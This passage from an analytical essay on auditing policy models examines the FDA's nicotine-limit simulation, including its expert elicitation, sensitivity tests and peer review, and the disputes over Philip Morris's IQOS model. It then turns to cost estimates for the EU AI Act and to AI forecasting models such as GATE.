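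The specialists answered each question once for the first year of the limit and once for later years. Each answer consisted of the lowest and highest plausible figures, the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the median. The interviewer asked for the extremes first and the median last, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The contractor queried answers that looked inconsistent, and one specialist revised the quitting estimates as a result. The agency received the answers without the specialists' names.

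The 2018 round did not include a second meeting. In 2015 the panel had met again to discuss its first answers, and six of the eight members then changed theirs.

The individual answers from 2018 show that the panel's 36% estimate for first-year quitting, which the FDA calls a median, is the average of seven medians.

| Specialist | Lowest plausible, first year | Median, first year | Highest plausible, first year | Median, later years |
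|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 28.5% | 63.5% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 47.5% | 70% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 7 | 7% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 90% | 50% |

No specialist's median is within seven points of 36%, and the median of their medians is 47.5%. Specialist 3's highest plausible figure is half the lowest that Specialists 1, 4 and 5 consider plausible, so if the true value is within Specialist 3's range, it is outside the ranges of those three.

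Specialist 3's answer of 5% for later years is odd in another way. It is well within the range in the FDA's baseline scenario, where 3.2% to 9.9% of smokers already quit each year, depending on age and sex. Yet all seven specialists said the limit would increase quitting in its first year. Specialist 3 may have assumed a lower normal quit rate than the model uses, and an auditor should ask the contractor about this.

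### What pooling hides

The FDA kept each specialist's answers together in the model, so no run combined one person's view of quitting with another's view of switching. It then pooled all 7,000 results with equal weight. The median estimate of extra quitters in the first year was 12.9 million, with a range of 0.8 to 24.8 million.

The agency traces the low end of that range to two specialists, presumably 2 and 3, who supplied 2,000 of the 7,000 runs, or 29%. The low results are a cluster, but a reader who sees 0.8 million labelled as the 5th percentile may conclude that very little quitting has about a one-in-twenty chance.

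The Sobol index can measure how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between specialists if "which specialist" is treated as an input. Assuming that each specialist's probability is spread evenly between neighbouring values, their average estimates of first-year quitting range from about 7% to 57%. The variance of those averages is about 345 and the variance of the pooled estimates is about 534, so disagreement between specialists accounts for about 65% of the uncertainty about quitting. That part would remain even if every specialist became certain of their own average.

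The small panel also makes the median of the specialists' medians unstable. If the eighth specialist had come back and agreed with Specialist 3, it would have dropped from 47.5% to 38%.

Adult smoking in 2027 is 9.1% in the baseline scenario and 0.3%, or 97% lower, at the bottom of the prediction range. Yet none of the specialists, answering individually, thought that more than 90% of smokers could quit in the first year. The program may apply the quit rate more than once before it counts the smokers of 2027. Someone with the code could check this.

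There are good arguments for pooling. The economists needed one distribution to calculate benefits, and if the FDA published seven sets of results, each side could quote its favourite. Combined forecasts also often do better than single ones, as the COVID-19 hub's combined ranges did. But the agency explains that it wanted individual estimates reflecting diverse opinions. It chose not to seek a consensus, and a pooled median looks like one.

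The FDA printed every specialist's answers in an appendix, which makes checks like these possible, but it did not print the model's results for each specialist. Publishing those results would take almost no extra work, because the runs are already grouped by specialist, and would make the projections easier to test. Officials could then see whether their decision depends on which specialists they believe. The decision on the nicotine limit probably doesn't, since even the lowest estimate of the benefits far exceeds the highest estimate of the costs. The specialists' disagreement matters much more for near-term forecasts, such as those of cigarette sales and tax revenue.

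### A test with trial evidence

The FDA also tried replacing the specialists' estimates of quitting with evidence from trials. Nicotine gum multiplies the chance of quitting by 1.49 and nicotine mouth spray by 2.48, and very-low-nicotine cigarettes seem to work about as well or better among smokers who want to quit. So the agency doubled every baseline quit rate.

In the town, doubling the quit rate led to 36.7 fewer smokers after five years. With the specialists' averages of 36% in the first year and 34% afterwards, there would be about 130 fewer. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of evidence, at least for the early years.

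The FDA reports only that the results of this test fell within the range from the specialists' estimates, and the table it cites has no row for the test. That range runs from 1.6 to 4.6 million deaths avoided by 2100, so falling within it is not very informative. The agency considers the doubling very likely a lower bound, because at least 60% of participants in one trial also smoked their usual brands, which they could not legally buy under the limit. That is a fair reason to prefer the specialists' figures for the main analysis, but the agency should still publish the test's results.

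### Illegal cigarettes and the risks of other products

The specialists assumed that people would obey the limit. To test how much the results depended on this, the FDA assumed that some smokers who would otherwise have quit would buy illegal full-strength cigarettes, and that up to 10% of the young people who would otherwise have been deterred from smoking would start on them. The table gives medians, with prediction ranges in brackets.

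| Would-be quitters who buy illegal cigarettes | Where the figure comes from | Extra quitters in the first year (millions) | Deaths avoided by 2100 (millions) | Life-years gained by 2100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Main analysis | 12.9 (0.8–24.8) | 4.3 (1.6–4.6) | 76.4 (26.5–82.5) |
| 3.8% | Estimated size of the illegal market in 2017 | 12.4 (0.7–24.6) | 4.3 (1.5–4.6) | 76.0 (24.6–82.3) |
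| 5.9% | Smokers who last bought cigarettes in a low-tax place | 12.1 (0.7–24.4) | 4.3 (1.4–4.6) | 75.8 (23.4–82.2) |
| 21% | Trial participants who smoked ordinary cigarettes against instructions: 78% of those given low-nicotine cigarettes, minus 57% of the control group | 9.9 (0.3–22.6) | 4.2 (0.9–4.5) | 73.9 (13.7–81.3) |

None of these figures measures the market that a nicotine limit would create. The first two describe illegal trade and tax avoidance while full-strength cigarettes are legal, and the third comes from a trial whose participants could still buy them in shops. The FDA calls 21% highly unlikely, because smokers would need a convenient illegal supply for the figure to be that high.

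Even at 21%, the median life-years gained fall by only 3%, but the bottom of the range falls by almost half. The median falls so little partly because the FDA multiplied the quit rates by 0.79. If the multiplier applies every year, as the description implies, a smoker who turns to illegal cigarettes one year can quit the next. In the town, where 36% of smokers quit every year, two of the 200 would still be smoking after ten years, and multiplying the rate by 0.79 raises that to seven. If instead 21% of the smokers, or 42 people, found a permanent illegal supplier and afterwards quit at the town's usual 5% a year, 25 of them would still be smoking after ten years. This second version seems at least as plausible, but the FDA did not report one like it.

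The agency also varied the risks of other products. It had estimated a gain of 76.4 million life-years by assuming that the extra risk of noncombusted products was 12% of that of smoking. The gain rose to 77.2 million when it assumed 7% and fell to 75.0 million when it assumed 20%. Different assumptions about people who use both kinds of product gave gains of 75.9 to 77.6 million. If the limit led 20% more people who would never have used tobacco to take up a noncombusted product, the gain would be 75.9 million.

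These changes are small because a smoker who switches still avoids at least 80% of the extra risk in every version. The tests don't include a version in which 50% of the extra risk remains, which was tested in one earlier e-cigarette model. The FDA also uses the version in which 20% remains to suggest what would happen if smokers switched to premium cigars or water pipes, which the limit doesn't cover. Those products burn tobacco, so 20% may be too low for them.

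The FDA concludes that, of all the assumptions it tested, those about the illegal market had the largest effect. This is true of the number of first-year quitters and the bottom of the range, but not of the median. The median gain is 70.9 million life-years with 10% more quitting in the baseline scenario, which is lower than in any of the illegal-trade tests.

Apart from the specialists' answers, the agency mostly changed one assumption at a time. The exception is the run with a menthol ban, which changed starting, quitting and switching together and cut the life-years gained by 21%. Some of those changes may have been larger than those in the tests of single assumptions. Still, an auditor should ask for one analysis that varies baseline trends, illegal trade and product risks together with the specialists' answers.

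### Sensitivity auditing

Every method so far takes the model's question and structure as given. Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing to examine both, along with the interests of the people who built and used the model. The table shows how its seven rules apply to the nicotine limit.

| Rule | What the auditor asks | The nicotine model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for mathematics used as rhetoric | Is the model more elaborate than its evidence? | It tracks about 1,800 groups to 2100, but the response to the limit comes from seven people |
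| Hunt for assumptions | What did the builders take for granted? | The limit goes on working equally well for over 70 years |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Did anyone shrink or inflate the uncertainty in the inputs? | Death rates and baseline trends have no range in the main analysis |
| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | Did the team test its weakest points and publish the results? | Yes for illegal trade, but the trial-based test has no published figures |
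| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders repeat the work? | Largely, if they have MATLAB |
| Do the right sums | Does the model answer the question people care about, and who loses? | It has no measure of what smokers lose if they enjoyed ordinary cigarettes |
| Do a thorough sensitivity analysis | Did the important inputs vary together? | Only the specialists' answers did |

The first rule conflicts with the idea that more detailed models are better. Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, describes a conjecture that adding detail reduces the error from omissions but adds the uncertainty of each new input, so total error is smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

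The Netherlands' public health institute estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. Other researchers went through the calculation and found 35 assumptions, many of them unstated. Workshop participants, including experts from the institute, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome ones were already built into the risk figures the institute had taken from other studies.

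The FDA's relative risk of 1.18 for noncombusted products came into its model in the same way. Its narrow confidence interval, 1.08 to 1.29, reflects only the sampling error in a study of men who used smokeless tobacco. An older scheme called NUSAP gives such numbers a "pedigree" score for the quality of the evidence behind them. Assumptions with a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result then get the most attention. The specialists' estimates of quitting meet both conditions, so they should come first. The 1.18 also has a weak pedigree, but it has little influence on the result, at least over the range the FDA tried.

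The sixth rule is about whose interests the model serves. The FDA built its model to evaluate a rule it wants to make, as tobacco companies build models of products they want to sell. These interests don't make the models wrong, but they affect what the modelers choose to count. The nicotine model doesn't divide people by income, so it can't show whether poorer smokers would gain the most from the limit or be the most likely to buy from illegal sellers. Saltelli and colleagues want people outside the profession, including those the policy affects, to take part in the audit, partly because they are more likely to notice such gaps.

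The 2015 edition of the European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* advises officials to use sensitivity auditing, which includes ordinary sensitivity analysis as one step, when stakeholders disagree strongly about the nature of the problem. The nicotine limit would qualify because the FDA treats it as a way to make cigarettes less addictive, while manufacturers treat it as a ban.

### Would two auditors reach the same findings?

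One objection is that auditors cannot apply the seven rules consistently. The rules include no measurements or pass marks, and Lo Piano and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap and that their order can change. Two competent auditors could therefore produce different lists of faults. A hostile auditor could use the rules to discredit any model, since every model has debatable assumptions. Saltelli and colleagues recognise this danger and cite the tobacco companies that exaggerated doubts about the harm of smoking.

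Defenders of NUSAP can reply that ordinary sensitivity analysis depends on judgement too. Somebody has to decide which inputs to vary and over what range, and the town's index fell from 31% to 2% when the range changed. Two analysts who use the same ranges will get the same index, but only because someone has already used judgement to choose those ranges. Lo Piano and colleagues also say that NUSAP's scores matter less than the reflection they prompt.

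This reply is sound but incomplete, because a department deciding whether to rely on a model needs findings that don't depend on which auditor it hired. It could ask two auditors to list the model's assumptions independently. The modellers would then numerically test every assumption that appears on both lists, and justify in writing any that appears on only one. Both auditors could still miss a wrong assumption, which is a reason to hire at least one of them from outside tobacco research.

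## Organising independent review

A department that wants outsiders to check a model has to decide which reviewers to choose, what to ask them, what they may see, whether a bad review can stop the proposal, and how much of the review to publish.

Each choice can let a serious fault through, even if the reviewers are honest and careful. Suppose the council sends an outside expert a written description of the town model and asks whether its assumptions are reasonable. The expert may well approve the 5% quit rate but won't learn that the program wrongly subtracts ten smokers every year, because the council didn't send the program or ask anyone to run it.

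Reviewers who can block a proposal get the model builders' full attention, but this power also gives ministers a reason to appoint lenient reviewers. Publishing the review is a milder sanction, but it is still useful because opponents of the rule will read it. The Aqua Book's minimum requirement, that the assurer be someone other than the analyst, is only a starting point.

### Four official review bodies

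In the UK, the Regulatory Policy Committee judges how well a department has supported its case for a policy, not whether the policy is a good idea. For a new rule it rates three areas: the reason for acting, the choice of options (including the effect on small firms) and the justification for the preferred option. A failure in any of them earns a red rating, meaning "not fit for purpose". The committee grades the department's scorecard of costs and benefits separately, from "good" to "very weak", and a poor grade does not trigger a red rating. Under the framework used before September 2023, it could fail a final assessment on its estimate of direct business costs. An assessment could now get a poor scorecard grade because of a faulty model and still be rated green, unless the error also undermined the case for the preferred option.

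Ministers can proceed despite a red rating. The committee gave one to the assessment of the Employment Rights Bill in November 2024, and the bill became law in December 2025.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews draft impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. Apart from the chair, half of its members come from outside the Commission. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative, and after a negative one the draft normally goes back for revision. After a second negative opinion, the commissioners can still decide to go ahead. The Commission wrote no impact assessment for its 2025 proposal to cut companies' sustainability reporting, so the Board had none to review.

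The strongest of these bodies is the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that listed the menthol rule as withdrawn. It can return a significant rule to the agency, which normally can't publish the rule until the review is finished. But the office works for the president and also checks rules against the president's priorities, so an agency can't treat its approval as a neutral judgement of the evidence.

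A separate document, the Office of Management and Budget's 2004 peer review bulletin, requires agencies to have outside experts review influential scientific information before releasing it. For the most influential assessments, the agency must also publish the reviewers' report and a written response. The bulletin exempts impact analyses that the White House office reviews, but not the models and data underneath them. It therefore covered the FDA's population model but not the economists' conversion of the model's output into $30.6 trillion.

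New Zealand explains its system in the Ministry for Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Regulatory Analysis Summaries* (2026). Before a proposal goes to Cabinet, a panel, usually of three people, checks whether the summary of the analysis is complete, convincing, based on proper consultation, and clear and concise. The panel then chooses one of three ratings:

- "Meets": the summary reaches the standard on all four criteria.
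- "Partially meets": it falls short on one criterion, but not badly.
- "Does not meet": it has one major deficiency or falls short on at least two criteria.

The agency's chief executive chooses the review panel or delegates the choice. Members must not have worked on the policy, though in a small agency they may come from the same team as the people who did. Officials must copy the panel's statement unedited into the Cabinet paper, but the panel can supply a shorter version if space is tight. Cabinet can go ahead whatever the panel's rating, but the ministry publishes cases of non-compliance.

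Some of the New Zealand rules deal well with political pressure. If a minister rules out feasible options before the analysis begins, the summary can't be rated higher than "partially meets", even if the officials did everything they could. Missing evidence doesn't lower the rating if it couldn't be obtained and the authors acknowledge the gap. Under that rule, the FDA would not get a lower rating for relying on seven specialists.

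The panels are less well equipped to check a simulation. They can ask for the calculations and modelling behind the costs and benefits, but the summary is limited to 20 pages, and the suggested time for a standard review is two to three weeks. The Ministry for Regulation concedes that people without subject expertise may find it hard to tell whether an analysis is robust. It advises panels to consider whether the numbers "seem intuitively reasonable", which is face validation.

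| Body | Independence | Can it stop a proposal? | Suitability for checking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | Outside the department, but advises the government | No | Reviews the written case; doesn't formally rate the cost and benefit figures |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Inside the Commission, with members from outside it | It can delay a proposal, but commissioners can overrule it | Reviews the assessment and its account of methods |
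| US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs | Outside the agency, but answers to the president | Yes, in practice | Reviews the economics; agencies arrange scientific review |
| New Zealand panels | Often inside the agency, but not the people who did the work | No | Can request the calculations; may lack the expertise |

All four work mainly from documents, so a department with an important model also needs a technical review like the one the US bulletin requires.

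### The FDA's review of its nicotine model

The FDA hired a consulting company, ICF, to organise the review of its nicotine model. ICF's *External Letter Peer Review of FDA's Methodological Approach* (2023) names the four reviewers: David Levy of Georgetown University, David Mendez of the University of Michigan, Rafael Meza of the BC Cancer Research Centre in Vancouver, and Andrea Villanti of Rutgers University. ICF selected them and screened them for conflicts of interest. In a letter review, each expert sends written comments, and the group doesn't meet to debate them.

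The reviewers answered five questions about the draft:

1. Is the model's framework appropriate?
2. Are the data and assumptions in the baseline scenario reasonable?
3. Are those in the policy scenario reasonable?
4. Is the treatment of uncertainty appropriate?
5. Do you have any other suggestions?

ICF published the comments in May 2023 under the labels Reviewer A to Reviewer D, without showing which reviewer had which label. In September the FDA published its replies to all 73 numbered comments. According to the introduction, an appendix covers extra papers that one reviewer had submitted, but the published file does not include it.

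All four reviewers approved of the basic framework, and Reviewer B called the analysis "outstanding". Their effort was uneven, with Reviewer C writing 34 comments, Reviewer B 17, and the other two 11 each, some of them only praise. The table shows the main requests for changes.

| What reviewers raised | What the FDA did | Did the main projection change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of switching between products came from old surveys (B, C) | Adopted the newer estimates they pointed to | Yes |
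| Infant death rates fall to about a tenth of their 2021 level by 2100 (B) | Added a test with constant death rates after 2060 | No |
| Fewer people are starting to smoke and more are quitting than the baseline assumes (C, D) | Added one test with a 25% fall in starting by 2030 and another with 10% more quitting | No |
| Using both kinds of product may be less risky than only smoking (B, C) | Added a test with a lower risk | No |
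| Smoking rates use data only up to 2018 (B) | Replied that it had no newer rates | No |
| The specialists gave their estimates in 2018 (C) | Listed this as a limitation and mentioned its new elicitation | No |
| Several doubtful inputs should vary together (C) | Listed this as a limitation | No |
| Results are not broken down by income or mental health (C) | Listed this as a limitation | No |

Additional tests have mostly settled Reviewer C's doubt that the FDA could estimate how people take up and give up e-cigarettes by scaling the figures for cigarettes. When the agency used rates from a survey that follows the same people over time, the number of deaths avoided by 2100 rose by 3.4%. When it replaced only the rates of starting, the number fell by 0.3%. In one of these tests, the share of people using noncombusted products in 2100 dropped from 12% to below 8%, with little effect on deaths.

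Reviewer C also asked about the combined effect of the uncertain inputs, and the FDA's answer was much weaker. The agency added a paragraph admitting that it hadn't assessed this and noting that each input had little effect by itself, which doesn't rule out interactions between them. It had four months between the review and its replies, easily enough time to test the inputs together.

In one case the FDA ran the wrong test. Reviewer D noticed that the program seemed to draw each specialist's answers to different questions independently. A specialist who imagines a weak limit would probably expect little quitting and little effect on young people, so those answers should be low together. Suppose a specialist thinks a rule would get either 20 or 100 people to quit smoking and deter either 10 or 50 from starting. If the two answers are independent, the total is 30, 70, 110 or 150 with equal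 probability, and the standard deviation is about 45. If they move together, the total is either 30 or 150, and the standard deviation is 60.

The FDA replied by mixing the seven specialists' answers at random and rerunning the model, and found no significant difference. Mixing the answers removes links between them, but the reviewer had asked about the effect of adding links. That effect may be small, as Reviewer D thought possible, but this test couldn't show whether it is. Neither document mentions a second round in which the reviewers could have pointed this out.

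Reviewer D was also the most doubtful about the specialists' estimates. The reviewer wrote that expert elicitation might be the best available method, but "sometimes, the best might not be good enough". The FDA answered that every specialist's estimates implied substantial health benefits. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to propose a limit, but not of the precise totals.

None of the five questions called for running the code, and none of the 73 comments mentions doing so. Reviewers A and D nevertheless praised the work as reproducible, apparently based on the documentation. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine had already referred the FDA's tobacco centre to guidance that the National Research Council wrote for environmental regulators in 2007. The council wrote that reviewing a model's documentation and results "is not sufficient peer review for many regulatory models", and recommended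 that some reviews include inspecting the code, running the model on several problems and comparing its results with known cases. ICF could have covered all of this by adding a sixth question and one more reviewer.

### Reviewers who helped to make the inputs

Three of the reviewers were established tobacco modellers. Levy created SimSmoke and Mendez developed the University of Michigan's model. Researchers had used both models in an analysis of a menthol ban for the FDA. Meza is a leading member of CISNET's lung cancer group. Villanti co-authored Levy's 2017 e-cigarette model.

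Some of the numbers in the FDA model were partly their own work.

| Input | Reviewers who worked on it | When it entered the FDA model |
|---|---|---|
| CISNET rates of starting and quitting smoking | Levy, Meza | In the 2015 version, with later updates |
| Switching rates published by Andrew Brouwer and colleagues in 2022 | Levy, Meza | Before the review |
| The same group's newer switching rates | Levy, Meza | After the review, at reviewers' suggestion |

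The second question therefore asked Levy and Meza, among others, whether estimates they had helped produce were reasonable. Two reviewers pointed the agency to the newer switching paper. ICF removed the names from the comments, so readers can't tell whether either reviewer was recommending their own work. Levy and Meza had also been the founding leaders of CAsToR, which the FDA helps fund and which urged the agency in 2025 to adopt the limit.

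None of this is evidence of bad faith. The FDA had reason to use the more recent switching estimates, whoever suggested them. Research grants are different from personal payments, and most people who understand these models have received money from the government or the industry. Mendez has also worked with the industry's modellers, as a co-author of the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

Such people are worth using because an outsider would have missed some of what they found. For example, Reviewer C suspected that the model might count some quitters twice. The CISNET quit rates describe everyone who stops smoking, including people who switch to e-cigarettes, and the FDA then applied a separate rate of switching. Suppose that in the town, the 5% of smokers who quit each year already include the 1% who switch. If a programmer adds another 1% for switching, 6% of smokers leave each year, and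 the baseline scenario ends with 146.8 smokers instead of 154.8. A reviewer has to know how the survey defines quitting to find this error. The FDA checked, found that the CISNET rates were generally lower than those from the newer survey, and concluded that any double counting would be minimal.

Everyone on the panel came from the same small field, so they could judge whether the FDA had used the usual methods properly but were less likely to ask whether those methods were good enough. A better panel might have two tobacco modellers, a specialist in expert elicitation, and a programmer with no connection to tobacco research who would run the code. ICF could also have published a list of the inputs each reviewer helped to produce and asked someone else to judge them. If anonymity helps reviewers to be frank, the organiser can keep comments anonymous and still mark any in which reviewers recommend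 their own work.

### The Institute of Medicine's review of SnapDragon

The FDA also commissioned a much more demanding review when it asked the Institute of Medicine to assess Sandia's agent-based model. The institute appointed a committee of 12 with expertise in modelling, tobacco use, economics and policy. The committee met five times between February and November 2014, questioned the developers in person and in writing, and commissioned papers from three outside experts. Before publishing, it asked the developers to check its description of the model.

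The SnapDragon model gives each person an opinion of a tobacco product between 0 and 1. Each person's opinion moves toward a weighted average of the opinions of their contacts in a social network, leaving out any that are too far from their own. People start using the product when their opinion rises above one threshold and stop when it falls below another.

In SnapDragon, opinions change behaviour but behaviour never changes opinions, which the Institute of Medicine found didn't match what researchers know about smoking. Suppose people start smoking when their opinion of it rises above 0.7 and stop when it falls below 0.3. If a teenager and all her friends have an opinion of 0.5, she won't start, whether all her friends smoke or none do. The model also has no category for former smokers, who account for a significant share of smoking-related deaths. Nobody had tested whether the model could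 predict how many people start or quit.

The committee recommended that the FDA stop pursuing SnapDragon as an aid to regulation. It did not list repairs, because fixing the faults would have meant building a different model. Reviewers can evidently reject a model even when the agency that wants it is paying for the review. But an early-stage model is easier to abandon than one that already supports a proposed rule, so comparing the two FDA reviews does not reliably show whether a committee is tougher than four reviewers writing letters.

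The Institute of Medicine also proposed a five-category framework for evaluating models and recommended that the FDA's tobacco centre adopt it or something similar. The table compares the framework with the questions in the 2023 review.

| Category | Example of a question | Did the 2023 review ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Were policymakers and other users available while the team designed the model? | No |
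| Technical best practices | How did the team measure uncertainty? | Yes, in most of the questions |
| Suitability | Do the methods and assumptions match the goal? | Partly, in the question about the framework |
| Communication | Could someone else reproduce the results? | No, though two reviewers offered an opinion |
| Policy outcomes | Did the results affect the agency's decision? | No |

The institute wanted the evaluation to begin early and continue while the team builds the model. It quoted the National Research Council's warning that review panels often accept the assumptions behind a model's basic design and examine only what follows. This is a risk for a model whose structure dates from 2015. Reviewer D did question why the model takes the rates of starting and quitting as given, since people probably affect one another. The FDA left this for future models.

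The framework has no scores or pass marks, and the institute warns against using it as a checklist. It is therefore more useful for writing questions for reviewers to answer than for comparing models.

### Philip Morris International's model for IQOS

Companies have a stake in the results of their models. In the US, a company needs the FDA's permission to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful than others. Altria built a model to support such a claim for a smokeless tobacco product. Muhammad-Kah, Pithawalla and colleagues (2019) describe it in *A Computational Model for Assessing the Population Health Impact*, and all but one of them worked for the company.

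The best-documented dispute is about IQOS, Philip Morris International's heated-tobacco product. The company applied for permission in December 2016, using its Population Health Impact Model, one of the models that Lee and colleagues later compared. The model covers 20 years and counts deaths from four diseases.

Max, Lempert and colleagues (2017), at the University of California, San Francisco, objected to the model in a public comment to the FDA, *Philip Morris's Population Health Impact Model Based on Questionable Assumptions*. They pointed out that the law requires the company to show a benefit to "the health of the population as a whole", and argued that the model couldn't show this. A journal version, *Modelling the impact of a new tobacco product* (Max, Sung and colleagues, 2018), compares the model with the FDA's 2012 draft guidance, which asks applicants to estimate effects on both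 illness and death and to consider seven groups of people.

Several of their criticisms are strong:

- The model counts deaths but not illness.
- It starts from the US population of 1990, when far more people smoked, although data for 2015 were available. This probably exaggerates the benefit.
- It leaves out other products such as e-cigarettes, so it can't show what happens if IQOS attracts people who would otherwise have vaped.
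- It ignores second-hand exposure.
- The rates of taking up IQOS come from the company's own studies of what people said before the product was on sale.

The model also assumes that IQOS leads between 0.4% and 1.5% of smokers to give up cigarettes each month, which amounts to between 5% and 17% a year. The company's paper, *Modeling the Population Health Impact of Introducing a Modified Risk Tobacco Product*, puts the share of smokers who successfully quit each year at about 5%. Max and colleagues doubted the assumption partly because many IQOS users keep smoking. In the company's research in Japan, 36% of IQOS users also used another tobacco product.

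The critics argue that counting only four diseases exaggerates the benefit of IQOS, but if IQOS is less harmful than smoking, leaving out the others makes the benefit look smaller. The critics would be right only if IQOS increased deaths from the missing diseases overall.

They could have made more of the company's other run, in which the smokers who would have switched, wholly or partly, gave up tobacco instead. The reduction in deaths was about 11 times greater for men and 13 times greater for women than with switching. Quitting removes 100% of the extra risk in the long run, and the company assumed that switching completely removes 80% and using both products removes 40%, so these assumptions alone can't produce a gap larger than 2.5 times. Part of the explanation may be that 10% of the people using both products return to smoking only cigarettes each month. An auditor would want to see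 which assumption accounts for the rest.

The company argued that stopping is best but most attempts fail. It said that about 80% of quitters return to smoking within a month, and that a less harmful product could help people who would otherwise go on smoking. The critics didn't refute this serious argument, but objected that the model assumed the favourable behaviour instead of showing that it would happen.

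According to *A scoping review of the toxicity and health impact of IQOS*, the FDA allowed the reduced-exposure claim in 2020 but found that the evidence did not show that IQOS, as people actually use it, would significantly reduce disease. This contradicts a 2018 statement by Max and colleagues that the agency had denied the application. When the company applied to make a claim for a newer version of the device, Max, Lempert and colleagues (2021) objected in *PMPSA's Population Health Impact Model for IQOS underestimates the health impact* that the model still didn't adequately address newer research.

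The critics were not neutral either. A grant from the National Cancer Institute and the FDA's tobacco centre supported the 2018 paper, although its authors declared no conflicts of interest and said the funders had no part in the work. Philip Morris International had far more money at stake, but a regulator can't settle the dispute by comparing the two sides' interests.

Like the reviewers of the FDA's own model, Max and colleagues worked from documents, so they could list doubtful assumptions but not say how much each one affected the results. The company has to give the FDA its model or code, so the agency could pay an independent programmer to run it, starting from a recent US population and using the rates of dual use that surveys have found since the launch. The agency could then publish the results next to the company's. It could also have the same programmer run the FDA's nicotine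 model.

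## Auditing the models behind frontier AI policy

The FDA wrote both the nicotine proposal and the model that supports it. In policy on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), think tanks, nonprofits and independent forecasters build most of the influential simulation models. They often publish them as blog posts, and officials, investors and journalists use the numbers. The audit steps used for tobacco also work on these models. Each of the five cases here applies the step most likely to expose the model's weakest point.

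### Official assessments and outside projections

The main official example is the impact assessment that the European Commission published in April 2021 with its proposal for the EU's AI Act. The assessment's cost figures come from a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study adds up the costs of complying with each requirement and doesn't simulate anything over time, so it resembles the spreadsheet for household grants more than the FDA's nicotine model.

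The US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it. The rule relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model. Its threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps), while the AI Act uses 10²⁵. Anyone setting such a threshold needs to know how many models it will cover in a few years. Researchers outside government made the projections examined below.

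Outside government, the best-known numbers come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and publishes a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Several forecasts extrapolate from it, including the one behind "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

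### Following one percentage through the AI Act debate

Three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry.

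The €31 billion figure is based on one number in the CEPS study, a compliance cost of 17% of investment. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that grades students, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements already. CEPS assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. CEPS thinks Mueller probably multiplied the 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

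An auditor can check the size of the difference by working backwards. If €31 billion is 17% of total investment, the total is about €182 billion. Applying the 17% to a tenth of that gives €3.1 billion, and the Commission's range gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. These are still upper estimates, because some companies already test their systems for accuracy or keep the required records.

Mueller also argued that about 35% of the economy by value fell into high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not whole sectors. But even Mueller's 35% would give only €10.9 billion. To reach €31 billion this way, every AI system in Europe would have to be high-risk.

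The dispute over small firms is more even. Mueller put the cost for a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a firm's procedures for controlling how it develops and tests a product) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that Mueller added €330,000 and €71,400, which makes €401,400. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defends counting the system, while Commission staff say that would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already have one. A survey of those companies could settle this, and without one neither side has shown what the typical small firm would pay.

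CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, but readers can check its main objection themselves. The pages Mueller cites don't exist in the impact assessment, because the figures come from the separate study.

The €31bn figure stayed in use after the dispute, and a 2026 article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, has it in the headline. By then lawmakers had rewritten much of the proposal and added duties for general-purpose models, which the 2021 study did not cover. For those models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each model. This doesn't contradict the 17%, because the two percentages cover different duties and systems and are measured against different investments. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so its interest was the opposite of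 Mueller's.

The original study would have passed a reporting check, because it listed its assumptions and caveats. The error arose when Mueller's paper reused the study's number. That paper needed a complete parameter entry like the one described for the town's quit rate, with a definition ("share of investment in a high-risk system, for a company that meets none of the requirements") and a note on where the model uses the number. Writing that entry would probably have exposed the mistake of multiplying the number by all AI investment.

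### GATE and a trend line

*GATE* (2025) describes an economic model of AI automation built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which make AI more capable. More capable AI takes over more of the tasks that people do, which makes the economy grow, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Its growth is "semi-endogenous", which means that it comes from research inside the model but new ideas get harder to find. GATE also has adjustment costs, which prevent investors from building everything at once.

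A trend model is much simpler. It takes past scores on a test and continues the line. If *H* is the length of task that AI can complete, *H*₀ is the length today and *d* is the time it takes to double, then after *t* months

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

| | GATE | Trend line |
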